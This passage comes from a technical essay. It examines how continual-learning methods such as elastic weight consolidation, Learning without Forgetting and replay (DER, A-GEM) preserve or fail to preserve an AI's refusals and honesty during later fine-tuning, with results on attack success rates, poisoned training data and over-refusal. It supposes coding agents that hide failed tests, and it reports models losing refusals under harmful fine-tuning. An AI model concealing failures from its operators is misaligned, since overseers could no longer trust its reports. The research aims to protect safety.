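Kirkpatrick and colleagues investigated why EWC performed worse than separate networks. They trained an agent on a single game, added random noise to its weights and recorded the score. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher values lowered the score less than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher estimates were informative. They then confined the noise to directions that, by the Fisher estimate, should not affect the network's output at all. The score still fell, by as much as it had when the noise was only weaker on the important weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, and that this is probably its main limitation.

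The two-weight example shows how much forgetting that error can cause. Suppose b matters as much as a, with a true importance of 10, but the old data contained no cases that depended on b, so its estimated importance is still 0.1. EWC would again settle at a = 0.909 and b = 2.818. The true loss on the old task would be ½[10 × 0.0083 + 10 × 3.31], or about 16.6, compared with 25 without protection. A correct estimate would have kept the old task's loss to 0.21, but the new task's loss would have stayed at 2.07, close to where it started.

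The main risk in using EWC to preserve values is that it will leave some of the relevant weights unprotected. A developer has to compute the importances on a set of prompts, which is a tiny sample of the situations in which a value applies. If the prompts consist of blunt requests for weapons and malware, the weights behind that kind of refusal will be rated important. Weights that matter only when an agent has an incentive to hide a failed test will be rated unimportant, so later training can change them with little penalty.

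EWC's estimate of a weight's importance also falls when the network is confident in the right answers. In a simplified model that either refuses or complies, a weight that acts directly on the log-odds of refusing has Fisher information p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal. This is 0.09 when p is 90% and about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. The smaller value is correct for tiny changes to the weight, which barely affect the probability of refusal, but months of training can move the weight much further. Van de Ven and Tolias encountered this problem with networks that learned to tell two digits apart so easily that the gradients almost vanished. EWC worked well on them only with penalty strengths several orders of magnitude above the usual range.

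Raising λ to compensate for a bad estimate also restricts weights that should be free to change. In the example, holding b near its old value takes λ = 100, which would also restrict every other weight with an estimated importance of 0.1, including the many that the old task doesn't depend on.

### Other estimates of what to protect

Several methods keep the idea of a penalty but get their information elsewhere. Synaptic Intelligence (SI), from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measures importance during training on the old task instead of afterwards. At every step it multiplies each weight's gradient by the distance the weight moves. The running total, ω, estimates how much of the fall in the loss was due to that weight. Its importance is then

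Ω = ω / (Δ² + ξ)

where Δ is how far the weight moved over the whole task and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If both weights in the example started the old task at 0 and ended at 1, a would have reduced the loss by 5 and b by 0.05. SI's penalty, which multiplies Ω by the squared distance from the old value, would then be 5(a−1)² + 0.05(b−1)², ignoring ξ. That is exactly the old loss, so SI and EWC agree here.

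They disagree about a weight that already had the right value before the task began. If b had started at 1, it would not have moved, and SI would have given it an importance of zero. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, point out that this happens with pretrained networks, which use many weights without changing them much. If SI were applied only during a language model's post-training, it would protect the weights that safety training changed but could fail to protect the pretrained weights they rely on.

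Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), Aljundi and colleagues' method, measures a weight's importance by how strongly the network's output responds to changes in it, averaged over whatever inputs are available. Because this doesn't use the loss, it needs no correct answers, so an operator could compute importance from prompts alone and keep updating it after release. The updating is meant to let a network forget what it no longer needs. Their example is a surveillance camera in a fixed position, which doesn't need to remember how objects look from other angles.

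Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) could fail to protect values when it adapts to the inputs an agent sees in use. It preserves behaviour on frequent inputs and lets weights that affect only rare ones change. A coding agent may go a year without being asked to help with a poisoning, and importance scores computed from its daily work would then be low for the weights behind that refusal. The operator would have to keep deliberately adding such requests to the data used to compute the scores.

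*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) introduces a method, LwF, that penalizes changes in the network's outputs rather than its weights, so the weights can move freely as long as the network preserves its old responses. Before training on a new task, LwF runs the new inputs through the old network and records the outputs. It then penalizes departures from those outputs while the network learns the new answers. This is a form of distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's outputs, in this case those of its own earlier version.

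Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new inputs may sample the old task poorly. This happened in van de Ven and Tolias's test on digit images with shuffled pixels, where images in one pixel order carry almost no information about images in another. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) averaged 72.6% accuracy, worse than plain training. By that reasoning, LwF should be nearly useless for preserving refusals while a model practises school mathematics.

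### Boundaries between things learned at different times

In another of van de Ven and Tolias's tests, a network learned 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. They scored it in three ways. In the task-incremental test, the network knew which pair an image came from and chose between two digits. In the domain-incremental test, it did not know the pair and only had to say whether the digit was the first or second of its pair. In the class-incremental test, it had to name the digit from all ten. These are average accuracies over the five pairs:

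| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| All data together | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

On the class-incremental test, EWC did no better than a network that always named one of the last two digits, which would score about 20%. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) argue in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* that this failure is inherent in the approach. To learn the boundary between 1s and 7s, a network has to train on both together. A penalty can preserve the boundary between 0s and 1s, but not one between 1s and 7s, because the network never learned it.

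Some values depend on boundaries of this kind. Suppose an agent's safety training covered requests to break into other people's computers, and its work after release includes authorized security testing. It has to refuse the first kind of request and help with the second, though it has never seen the two side by side. EWC could preserve its old refusals and still leave it refusing authorized tests, or helping an attacker who claims to be doing an audit. The comparison is loose, because a pretrained language model has already learned a good deal about authorization, whereas the digit networks were trained from scratch. But the model also gets no label marking a request as a test of its values, so the task-incremental scores are the least relevant ones.

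### What accumulates over a long sequence

The original version of EWC adds a separate penalty for every finished task, so it needs more memory and computation with each one. Van de Ven and Tolias describe a variant, online EWC, that sums each weight's importance across tasks and uses a single penalty for moving away from the weights as they were after the latest task. SI and MAS also update their reference point to the latest weights after each task.

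In the two-weight example, such sums let later tasks gradually erode a value. Suppose the value is best preserved at a = 1, with importance 10, and every later task is best at a = 0, with curvature 1. After one task, online EWC puts a at 10/11. The importance rises to 11 and the penalty is now centred on 10/11, so the next task moves a to 10/12. After n tasks, a is 10/(10 + n). Ten tasks halve it, and 90 reduce it to 0.1. The loss on the value is then about 4.1, compared with the 5 that plain training would have caused on the first task.

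Elastic weight consolidation uses the posterior from old training as the prior for new training. Under Bayes' rule, enough new evidence outweighs any prior, so the method is working as designed when new training overrides what the model learned earlier. This is sensible for a skill such as recognizing digits, where new data may correct old mistakes. But developers who train a model not to deceive its users want a rule that holds even after ten thousand examples in which deception is commercially useful.

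The accumulated importance also slows correction. After the first ten tasks, a is 0.5 and its importance is 20. A further task that was best at a = 1, such as renewed value training, would move a only one twenty-first of the way back to 1 unless the operator loosened the penalty. If importance only grows, the network must eventually become unable to learn much of anything new, which is one route to the loss of plasticity that networks can show after many updates. The version of SI in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) replaces negative importance estimates with zero, so no new task can reduce the protection given to earlier ones.

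How quickly EWC makes a network resistant to change varies in practice. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) applied EWC to successive batches of photographed objects, averaging the weights' importances across batches and capping them. After three batches, only about one weight in a thousand had reached the cap. Most weights were still free to change, but a continually learning agent would train on many more than three batches.

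### Fisher penalties on aligned models

Springer and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use Fisher information for safety. If a model starts out answering safety prompts exactly as its developers intended, the harm from a small change Δθ in its weights is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the full Fisher matrix on those prompts. EWC's penalty has the same form but keeps only the diagonal of F. When the training path curves, EWC also works better than a filter on the first gradient, because its penalty keeps pulling weights back toward their starting values regardless of what moved them. But EWC measures importance only at the starting point, and the formula holds only for small changes.

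Recent methods adapt the penalty to particular systems. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) splits each LoRA update into an alignment-critical part and a task-specific part, and applies a Fisher penalty only to the first. *Act on What You See* (2026) trains a robot first to move considerately among people and then to brake before collisions. It computes Fisher information on safe scenes and uses ordinary EWC so that learning to brake does not overwrite the considerate movement.

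*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) deals with guard models, which screen the actions of other AI agents. Its method penalizes changes in the model's internal activations along safety-related directions, and updates the weighting of those directions every 50 training steps instead of fixing it in advance. The paper calls this weighting Fisher information, but the formula averages squared activations and contains no gradients, so it measures how active a direction is and only indirectly how much the model's decisions depend on it.

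Alssum and colleagues tested whether EWC and LwF could preserve refusals during their harmless fine-tuning, using a safety-trained Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Their version of LwF matched the safe model's last internal representation of each new example instead of its output probabilities. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by the score on the new task:

| Method | School mathematics | Sentiment of reviews | Code |
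|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |

EWC reduced the damage on all three tasks but still did poorly on two of them. After training on mathematics, the model complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. After training on code, it refused most of them but had learned less than half as much about programming. The penalty was too weak for mathematics and too strong for code, which is a problem for an agent whose future tasks nobody can list in advance. Replaying stored safety examples preserved refusals better than EWC on all three tasks.

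The LwF result is more surprising. Holding the model's representation of mathematics problems steady preserved nearly all its refusals, even though those problems are unrelated to harmful requests such as one for a bomb recipe. The shuffled-digit results suggested the opposite. The refusals likely survived because a large language model processes all its inputs with many of the same components, so stability on mathematics constrains its behaviour elsewhere. This is encouraging for preserving values, because the method needs no list of value-relevant prompts. LwF also kept over-refusal at or below 3%.

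In a further test with a Mistral model, LwF cut the attack success rate from 83.7% to 12.5% but lowered the mathematics score from 49.8 to 36.6. It also gave much less protection when the new data included enough harmful examples. The attack success rate was 2.7% when harmful examples made up 10% of the mathematics data, but 55.6% when they made up 20%. The 2.7% figure may be a copying error, since the LwF results at the 10% level are almost identical to those for clean data on all three tasks.

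### Hard limits on the weights

A strong enough incentive can always outweigh a penalty. In the two-weight example, if the new task's curvature for a were 100 instead of 1, EWC would let a fall to 0.09, and the old loss from a would be 4.1 out of a possible 5. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, ICML 2026) presents CertAlign, which forbids such changes outright. It confines later training to a region of weights where every setting provably keeps the behaviour learned on the first task. In two small simulated environments, Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, it was the only method tested that preserved the old behaviour both in the proof and in practice, and the agent could still learn.

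*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) describes a closely related method by the same researchers. It starts with an agent that can cross a frozen lake on a grid without falling into the holes. The method lists every square from which some move leads into a hole and marks the safe moves. It then computes a box around the agent's weights, with lower and upper limits for each weight, such that any network inside the box gives the highest probability to a safe move on every listed square. The proof uses the fact that if three of four moves are safe and their combined probability is above ¾, at least one of them has a probability above ¼ and the unsafe move has a probability below ¼, so the most probable move is safe. The agent then trains on a second lake with holes in different places, and after every step the method moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest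 limit.

All the trained agents mastered the second lake. When they were tested again on the first, the agent with the box chose safely on every dangerous square, the EWC agent on 94% of them, and the agent with no protection on 88%, averaged over ten runs. But only 60% of the EWC agent's trips across the lake and 10% of the unprotected agent's were free of accidents, because a single bad square on the usual route is enough to cause one. A value score averaged over many prompts could likewise conceal frequent failures in practice.

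Extending the guarantee to a value such as honesty would require several things that language models lack. The lake's dangerous squares can be listed, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, which is far too many to list. The guarantee would also need a rule that classifies every possible action as honest or dishonest as reliably as a map marks holes. The proof assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, whereas language models usually sample at random. Finally, the method for calculating the box gives looser bounds for deeper networks, so a large model's certified box might be too small to learn anything in.

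Even a complete certificate would cover only the old situations. The box guarantees that the agent still avoids the holes in the first lake, but the agent has to learn about the holes in the second from experience. Similarly, an agent certified as honest on its developers' test scenarios would have no guarantee of honesty in a job that those scenarios did not describe.

### The drift to expect under a penalty

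If these methods are used to protect an agent's values, those values should drift unevenly. A penalty based on weight importance should slow the loss of a value most in situations like those used to compute the importances, and much less elsewhere. Training on a new task will mostly change the weights that looked unimportant, so other values that depend on those weights will be damaged most. A stronger penalty should make the drift more even but slow learning. Values should also drift more evenly under Learning without Forgetting (LwF), as long as the agent's new work does not contain much bad conduct.

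An operator could easily mistake this pattern for success, because refusal prompts are the obvious material for both computing importances and simple monitoring, so the test would examine the behaviour that the penalty protects best. A fairer experiment would compute the importances from refusals alone, train one copy of an agent with the penalty and one without it on the same months of coding work, and then test both copies on refusals and on honest reporting of failed tests. If the Fisher estimates understate the uncertainty in the weights as much as they did in the Atari agent, the penalized copy should be clearly better than the other at refusing, but only slightly more honest about failed tests.

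## Rehearsing old examples during new training

In replay, the trainer keeps some examples from earlier training and mixes them into every later round, whereas elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) are meant to preserve old behaviour without reusing the old data. Using replay to preserve an agent's values would mean repeating part of its safety training whenever it learns from its work.

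### Practising old and new together

The simplest form of rehearsal is experience replay, which stores a fixed number of old examples in a buffer and mixes a few of them into each batch of new ones. Each training step then reduces errors on both. If the buffer represents the old task well, the network ends up close to what it would have been if trained on all the data at once.

In the two-weight example, experience replay and EWC reach the same weights, because EWC's penalty there equals the old loss. They differ when EWC's estimate of a weight's importance is wrong. In the case where b mattered as much as a but was estimated to be unimportant, the old loss rose to about 16.6 under EWC. Replay would have kept it at about 0.21 if some of the stored examples depended on b, because those examples would have produced errors as soon as b moved. If none depended on b, replay would have failed just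 as badly.

A common way to fill the buffer is reservoir sampling. Once a buffer of size M is full, the nth example in the stream enters with probability M/n and replaces a randomly chosen stored example. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, and the method doesn't require knowing where tasks begin and end. Relying on it to preserve an agent's values would be a mistake. If 10,000 safety examples came first and 990,000 examples of ordinary work followed, a buffer of 500 would contain about five safety examples, so an operator would have to reserve space for them.

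### Using old examples as a brake

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in the same paper as backward transfer, uses stored examples only to check each update. Before each step, it computes the loss gradient on each earlier task's examples. If the new task's gradient conflicts with any of these, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector that conflicts with none. Finding that vector requires solving an optimization problem at every step, which becomes slow as tasks accumulate.

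Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the many checks with one. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) draws a random batch from the stored examples of all earlier tasks and computes a single gradient on it, g_ref. If the dot product of g_ref with the new gradient g is negative, training uses this instead of g:

g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] g_ref

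The formula gives the vector closest to g that does not conflict with g_ref. The shortest correction is parallel to g_ref, so g̃ = g + α g_ref for some number α. Setting g̃ · g_ref to zero gives α = −(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref).

After the first step of plain training in the two-weight example, a is 0.9 and b is 1.2. The new task's gradient is (0.9, −1.8) and the old task's is (−1, 0.02). Their dot product is −0.936, so the formula changes the new gradient to (−0.036, −1.781). The next step barely changes a and moves b to 1.38, about as far as plain training would. The old loss rises from 0.052 to 0.054, whereas plain training would have raised it to 0.188.

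A-GEM did not change the first step, because the old task's gradient is zero at its minimum. On later steps, it uses a linear approximation to block updates that would increase the old task's loss, and it leaves other updates unchanged. It does not repair damage that has already occurred.

A-GEM runs about 100 times faster than GEM and needs about a tenth of the memory, but it doesn't protect each task separately, so one task can get worse as long as the average does not. If the stored examples covered both refusals and honesty, a training step that improved refusals a lot and harmed honesty a little would still be allowed.

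### Storing the old model's outputs

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, kept more information about each example. Their method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores the network's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible answer before turning them into probabilities. It then trains on

L_new + α × average of ‖z − h(x)‖²

where L_new is the loss on the new task, z is the stored logits for an old input x, h(x) is the current network's logits for the same input, and α sets how much the old outputs count. This is distillation, as in LwF, but on old inputs instead of new ones. A label records only that an image shows a 2, while the logits also record that it looks a little like a 3. DER makes no use of the correct answers. A variant, DER++, adds ordinary replay of those answers.

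Buzzega and colleagues compared the methods on two sequences. In one, a network learned ten kinds of photographed object, two at a time, and then had to name an object from all ten. In the other, it learned to read digits under 20 different shuffles of the pixels. These are average accuracies at the end:

| Method | Photographs | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 19.6% | 40.7% |
| Online EWC | 19.5% | 75.8% |
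| Synaptic Intelligence | 19.5% | 65.9% |
| A-GEM, 5,120 stored images | 22.0% | 73.3% |
| Experience replay, 200 stored images | 44.8% | 72.4% |
| Experience replay, 5,120 stored images | 82.5% | 89.9% |
| DER, 200 stored images | 61.9% | 81.7% |
| DER, 5,120 stored images | 83.8% | 91.7% |
| All data together | 92.2% | 94.3% |

Replay's advantage is clearest on the photographs, because it lets the network learn to tell apart objects from different tasks, which a penalty cannot do. Buzzega and colleagues add that a weight's importance, measured once on an early task, can become unreliable after the network has changed. Replay measures the errors on old examples again at every step. Chaudhry and colleagues found that EWC barely improved on plain training when the network saw each example only once, as tends to happen with work after release.

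Replay needs enough stored examples to work well. With 200 stored digits, replay did slightly worse than online EWC. On a harder set of photographs with 200 classes, a buffer of 200 images held about one per class, and experience replay scored 8.5%, compared with 7.9% for plain training.

Replay's advantage over penalty methods is smaller in some language-model tests. In *From Weights to Features* (2026), EWC and Synaptic Intelligence prevented about two thirds of the forgetting that unprotected fine-tuning caused. A newer penalty, on changes in the model's internal features, did about as well as replaying 2% to 10% of the old examples. But *SuRe* (2025) reports that replaying even randomly chosen examples works better on sequences of language tasks than researchers often acknowledge. Replaying the examples to which the model had assigned the lowest probability made little difference on short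 sequences but raised final accuracy from 69.1% to 72.1% on long ones.

### What it costs to keep the old data

Storing logits takes far more space than storing text, because a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position. For 500 answers of 200 tokens each and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that makes 12.8 billion scores, or about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the text of the answers would fit in a megabyte. An operator can avoid storing the logits by keeping the old model and recomputing them, but this requires running two models during training.

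Replaying more old examples takes more computation. The method in *CAMR* (2026) learns a stream of up to 150,000 facts and replays at most four old facts for each new one, or 600,000 in total. Replaying the whole history each time a new fact arrived would take more than 11 billion replays. The first portion of replay also tends to help the most. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports training a 6-billion-parameter model on English, French and German text in turn. Its final loss, averaged across the three languages, was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 when replay made up 25% of the training, and 0.97 at 50%.

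Getting old examples can be harder than replaying them. Developers rarely publish their training data, so a company that adapts someone else's model has no original examples to replay. Marek and colleagues partly solved this problem. They gave a small Llama 3.2 assistant only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote text resembling its pretraining data. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, while penalizing changes in its outputs on those documents, measured by KL divergence. It kept almost all its performance on three tests of science and general knowledge.

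Public documents from another developer's training set worked equally well when the penalty kept the model's outputs on them unchanged. But when the researchers trained the model on those documents as ordinary text, it forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest that the model was learning another unfamiliar distribution.

The self-written documents included a medical trial report, a retelling of Cinderella and some Python code. Few texts of this kind call for a refusal, and Marek and colleagues did not test refusals. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, however, LwF preserved most refusals by holding steady a model's representations of mathematics problems. Rehearsing self-written documents might therefore protect refusals too, but an operator would have to check.

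### Refusals after clean and poisoned training

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum and colleagues compared replay with EWC and LwF on the same Llama 2 model, which had been safety-trained on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests answered with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful, answered helpfully. The new data was 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews or 10,000 programming tasks. The replay methods could draw on stored safety examples equal to 5% of the new data, because earlier work had found that this was enough and that larger shares caused over-refusal.

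They also tested model merging, which combines separately saved versions of a model after training. Their method, MagMax, computes how far each weight has moved from the pretrained model, both after safety training and after training on the new task. For each weight it keeps the larger change, then scales the result and adds it to the pretrained weights. This requires the old weights but no old examples. The weakness is that a large change isn't necessarily important, as with b in the two-weight example.

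In a second experiment, one tenth of the new data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. These are the attack success rates (ASR), averaged over three sets of harmful requests. Dashes mark combinations that the researchers did not test:

| Method | Maths, clean | Sentiment, clean | Code, clean | Maths, poisoned | Sentiment, poisoned | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
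| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | – | – | – |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | – | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

On clean data, A-GEM and DER kept nearly all the refusals and reduced performance on the new tasks only slightly. DER lowered the mathematics score from 24.8 to 22.0, the sentiment score from 95.4 to 94.4 and the programming score from 20.7 to 18.9. A-GEM lowered only the mathematics score, to 22.6. MagMax reduced performance more, with a programming score of 14.6. Another replay method, Refresh Learning, which makes the model unlearn a little before each step, had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.2% or less, but lowered the sentiment score by eight points.

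A-GEM's success is surprising, given how little it helped on photographs. One likely reason is that training on mathematics conflicts with refusals only occasionally, so it is enough to limit the updates that would raise the loss on stored examples. Poisoned data contradicts the old refusals directly, and A-GEM failed on it. Alssum and colleagues attribute the failure to this conflict. They also say that A-GEM formally ensures that the loss on the stored examples will not rise, but the guarantee holds only for very small steps. DER keeps pulling the model back towards its old outputs even after damage has occurred, which would explain why it worked better.

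DER also kept the ASR low in harder tests. With 30% harmful examples in the mathematics data, its ASR was 4.8%, compared with 84.8% for plain fine-tuning. With 10% harmful examples and only 50 stored safety examples instead of 250, its ASR was 3.5%. In the other two model families, DER cut the ASR after mathematics training from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral 7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma 2B. Gemma's mathematics score also rose slightly.

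DER's main drawback was that it refused more harmless requests. After poisoned training, the DER models refused 14.4%, 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, depending on the task. These rates were 1.3% or below with plain fine-tuning and also low with LwF. Alssum and colleagues do not report how often the safety-trained model refused such requests before task 2, so it is unclear whether DER preserved the model's existing caution or added to it.

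### Retaining a value or training a new one

Replay can train a model either to give the stored answers or to reproduce its own earlier outputs. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated these two training signals in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to train two released assistants, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on three tasks in a row: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. The replay buffer held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 similar but harmless requests with helpful answers, and each model trained on all 500 alongside each task.

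The training loss was

task loss + β × error on the stored answers + α × distance from the original model's logits

Setting β = 1 and α = 0 gives experience replay. The reverse gives DER, and setting both to 1 gives DER++. With both at zero, the model trains on the tasks alone. The table gives the final results, averaged over three task orders. Over-refusal here is the share of 500 deliberately difficult harmless requests that the model refused:

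| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers (experience replay) | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Old outputs (DER) | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both (DER++) | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

On Mistral, training on the stored answers reduced the attack success rate to 51.1 points below the original model's and raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Matching the old outputs reduced the attack success rate by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1.

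Only DER kept Mistral close to its original behaviour. Experience replay produced a lower ASR, but this does not show that it prevented forgetting better. The original Mistral complied with about half of all harmful requests, so a method that only prevented forgetting would have left that rate unchanged. Experience replay instead taught the model to refuse much more often than it ever had. Training without any protection raised Mistral's ASR by 17.5 points, and experience replay lowered it by about three times as much.

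Ruellan and Benavides-Prado filtered the buffer to include only harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless ones it already helped with. Training on these examples still changed the model's behaviour on many requests outside the buffer. Even with 150 examples of helpfulness in the buffer, it refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests.

Retaining old behavior preserves a model's faults as well as its virtues. After training with DER, Mistral still complied with nearly half of harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. This problem did not appear in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, probably because the model had just had extensive safety training, so preserving its behavior kept it safe.

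The best method depends on the operator's purpose. If evaluators have tested an agent and approved it for release, their results remain valid only while it behaves as it did in the tests, which is a reason to match its old outputs. If the agent was not safe enough originally, it needs new safety training. Experience replay provides some of this training, but calling it preservation would hide that someone is changing the agent's values at every update.

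On Mistral, combining the signals gave results between those of experience replay and DER, but closer to experience replay. In two task orders, reducing the share of harmful requests in the buffer from 70% to 50% while training on both signals lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points and raised the ASR by 1 to 6 points.

None of this was visible in the new skills. Mistral's final code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every kind of training, and replay slightly reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks. An operator who monitored only an agent's work could not have told a model that refused 4% of difficult harmless requests from one that refused 66%. The contrast between the two signals recurred across three random seeds and in a smaller check on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. But automated judges produced all the scores, and the harmful requests were fixed in advance, so persistent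 attackers might succeed more often.

### The order of the tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also varied the order of the three tasks. Without replay, every order left both models complying with more harmful requests than at the start, but the amount varied a great deal. Llama began with an ASR of 5.8%:

| Order of tasks | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
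| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

The same 15,000 examples produced a final ASR between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending on the order of the tasks. Science questions did little harm when they came first, but the ASR was highest when they came last. The damage from a task therefore depends on what the model has already learned, which testing each kind of work separately would have missed. Training on code after summaries and science reversed some of the damage, lowering the ASR by 14 points, though it stayed far above its original level. On Mistral, the final ASR ranged from 57.9% to 76.2%.

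The damage did not require varied training data. Training on three successive batches of code alone, with a third as much data in total, raised the ASR by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

Replay with both signals nearly removed the effect of order. The final attack success rate ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama. This is useful for agents because operators seldom control the order in which work arrives.

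Order mattered less in *SafeAnchor*, in which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2 on medicine, law and code in all six orders. Without protection, the model's combined safety score fell from 91.4 to between 40.5 and 44.9, depending on the order. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the difference has no single obvious cause.

### What happens to the refusal direction

Researchers have tried to locate refusal inside a model by averaging its internal activations separately over harmful and harmless prompts, then taking the difference. In many models, removing this refusal direction from the activations stops most refusals. Monitoring the direction instead of behaviour would be convenient for an operator if any rotation could be treated as a sign that the value was weakening.

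Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far the direction rotated during training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. On Mistral, DER kept the similarity to the original direction at 0.976. Training on the tasks alone lowered it to 0.737, and experience replay lowered it to 0.718. The last two methods rotated the direction by almost the same amount, but one left the model with an ASR of 69.6% and the other with 1.0%, so the rotation reflected a change in the model but not whether it had become safer.

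They then removed each trained model's own refusal direction and counted how many refusals disappeared. On Llama, the original model lost 69% of its refusals and the DER model lost 71%, but the experience replay model lost only 6%. This fits the view that experience replay builds a new behaviour, since the refusals no longer depended much on the feature that had produced them. However, the experiment covered only one layer, and the new refusals may depend on a direction in another. On Mistral the gap was smaller, at 19% for experience replay and 32% for DER.

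*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method designed to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, and reports attack success rates comparable to those of the original safety-aligned models. The two results are compatible because preserving the structure keeps a model near its original level of safety, which is good enough if that level was high.

### Examples that stand for a value

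Replay protects what its stored examples represent. It suits refusals well, because a short request and a short answer show the whole behaviour. Honesty in a coding agent is harder to capture, because a useful example would need to contain a job, a failed test, some pressure to hide the failure and a truthful report. The buffer would also need many such examples from different kinds of work, since one example per category achieved little on the photographs with 200 classes. The replay experiments on language models described here concentrated on refusals, so they provide little evidence about whether a buffer of refusals would also keep an agent honest.

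Even a well-chosen buffer rehearses behaviour but not the reasons behind it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) illustrates the difference with a trivial habit, putting final answers in a box. A model trained only on boxed answers to mathematics problems boxed 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer also stated the rule, the model boxed 94.5%. When an irrelevant sentence replaced the rule, it boxed 62.5%. The researchers cannot explain this result, so understanding the rule may not account for the whole effect.

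An operator can store the agent's reasons along with its conduct. The replayed answers could explain why the agent reports a failed test, and DER could train the updated model to match the old model's outputs on those explanations. This would require the original model to have given sound reasons.

### Keeping the rehearsal going

A model's weights do not contain its replay buffer, so whoever trains it next has to have the examples, include them and check the effect. This is realistic in Alssum and colleagues' setting, where customers upload data to a provider that controls the training. But someone who downloads an open model can leave out the safety examples, unknowingly or on purpose, and the protection ends with the next update. Timing can matter too, because de la Fuente and Conmy found that replaying general instructions preserved a trained behaviour when they mixed the instructions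 in from the start, but eroded it when they added them afterwards.

The best reply to these worries is that replay has needed few examples in tests. Fifty safety examples, equal to 1% of the new data, were enough for DER to keep the attack success rate at 3.5% despite poisoned data. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, replaying 500 examples alongside 5,000 new ones kept the rate below its original level in all six task orders. Minder and colleagues' models were also harder to jailbreak if their reflections on values appeared again in midtraining. An operator who already runs a training pipeline could add replay on this scale at little expense.

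Guo, Wu and Yiu's results are less reassuring. They mixed 10% safety data into each stage of training and recorded a combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias. On Llama 2, the score fell from 91.4 to 64.8 after three subjects, which was still better than the 52.1 with EWC. After two more subjects, finance and general science, the score with rehearsal was down to 50.9 and showed no sign of levelling off.

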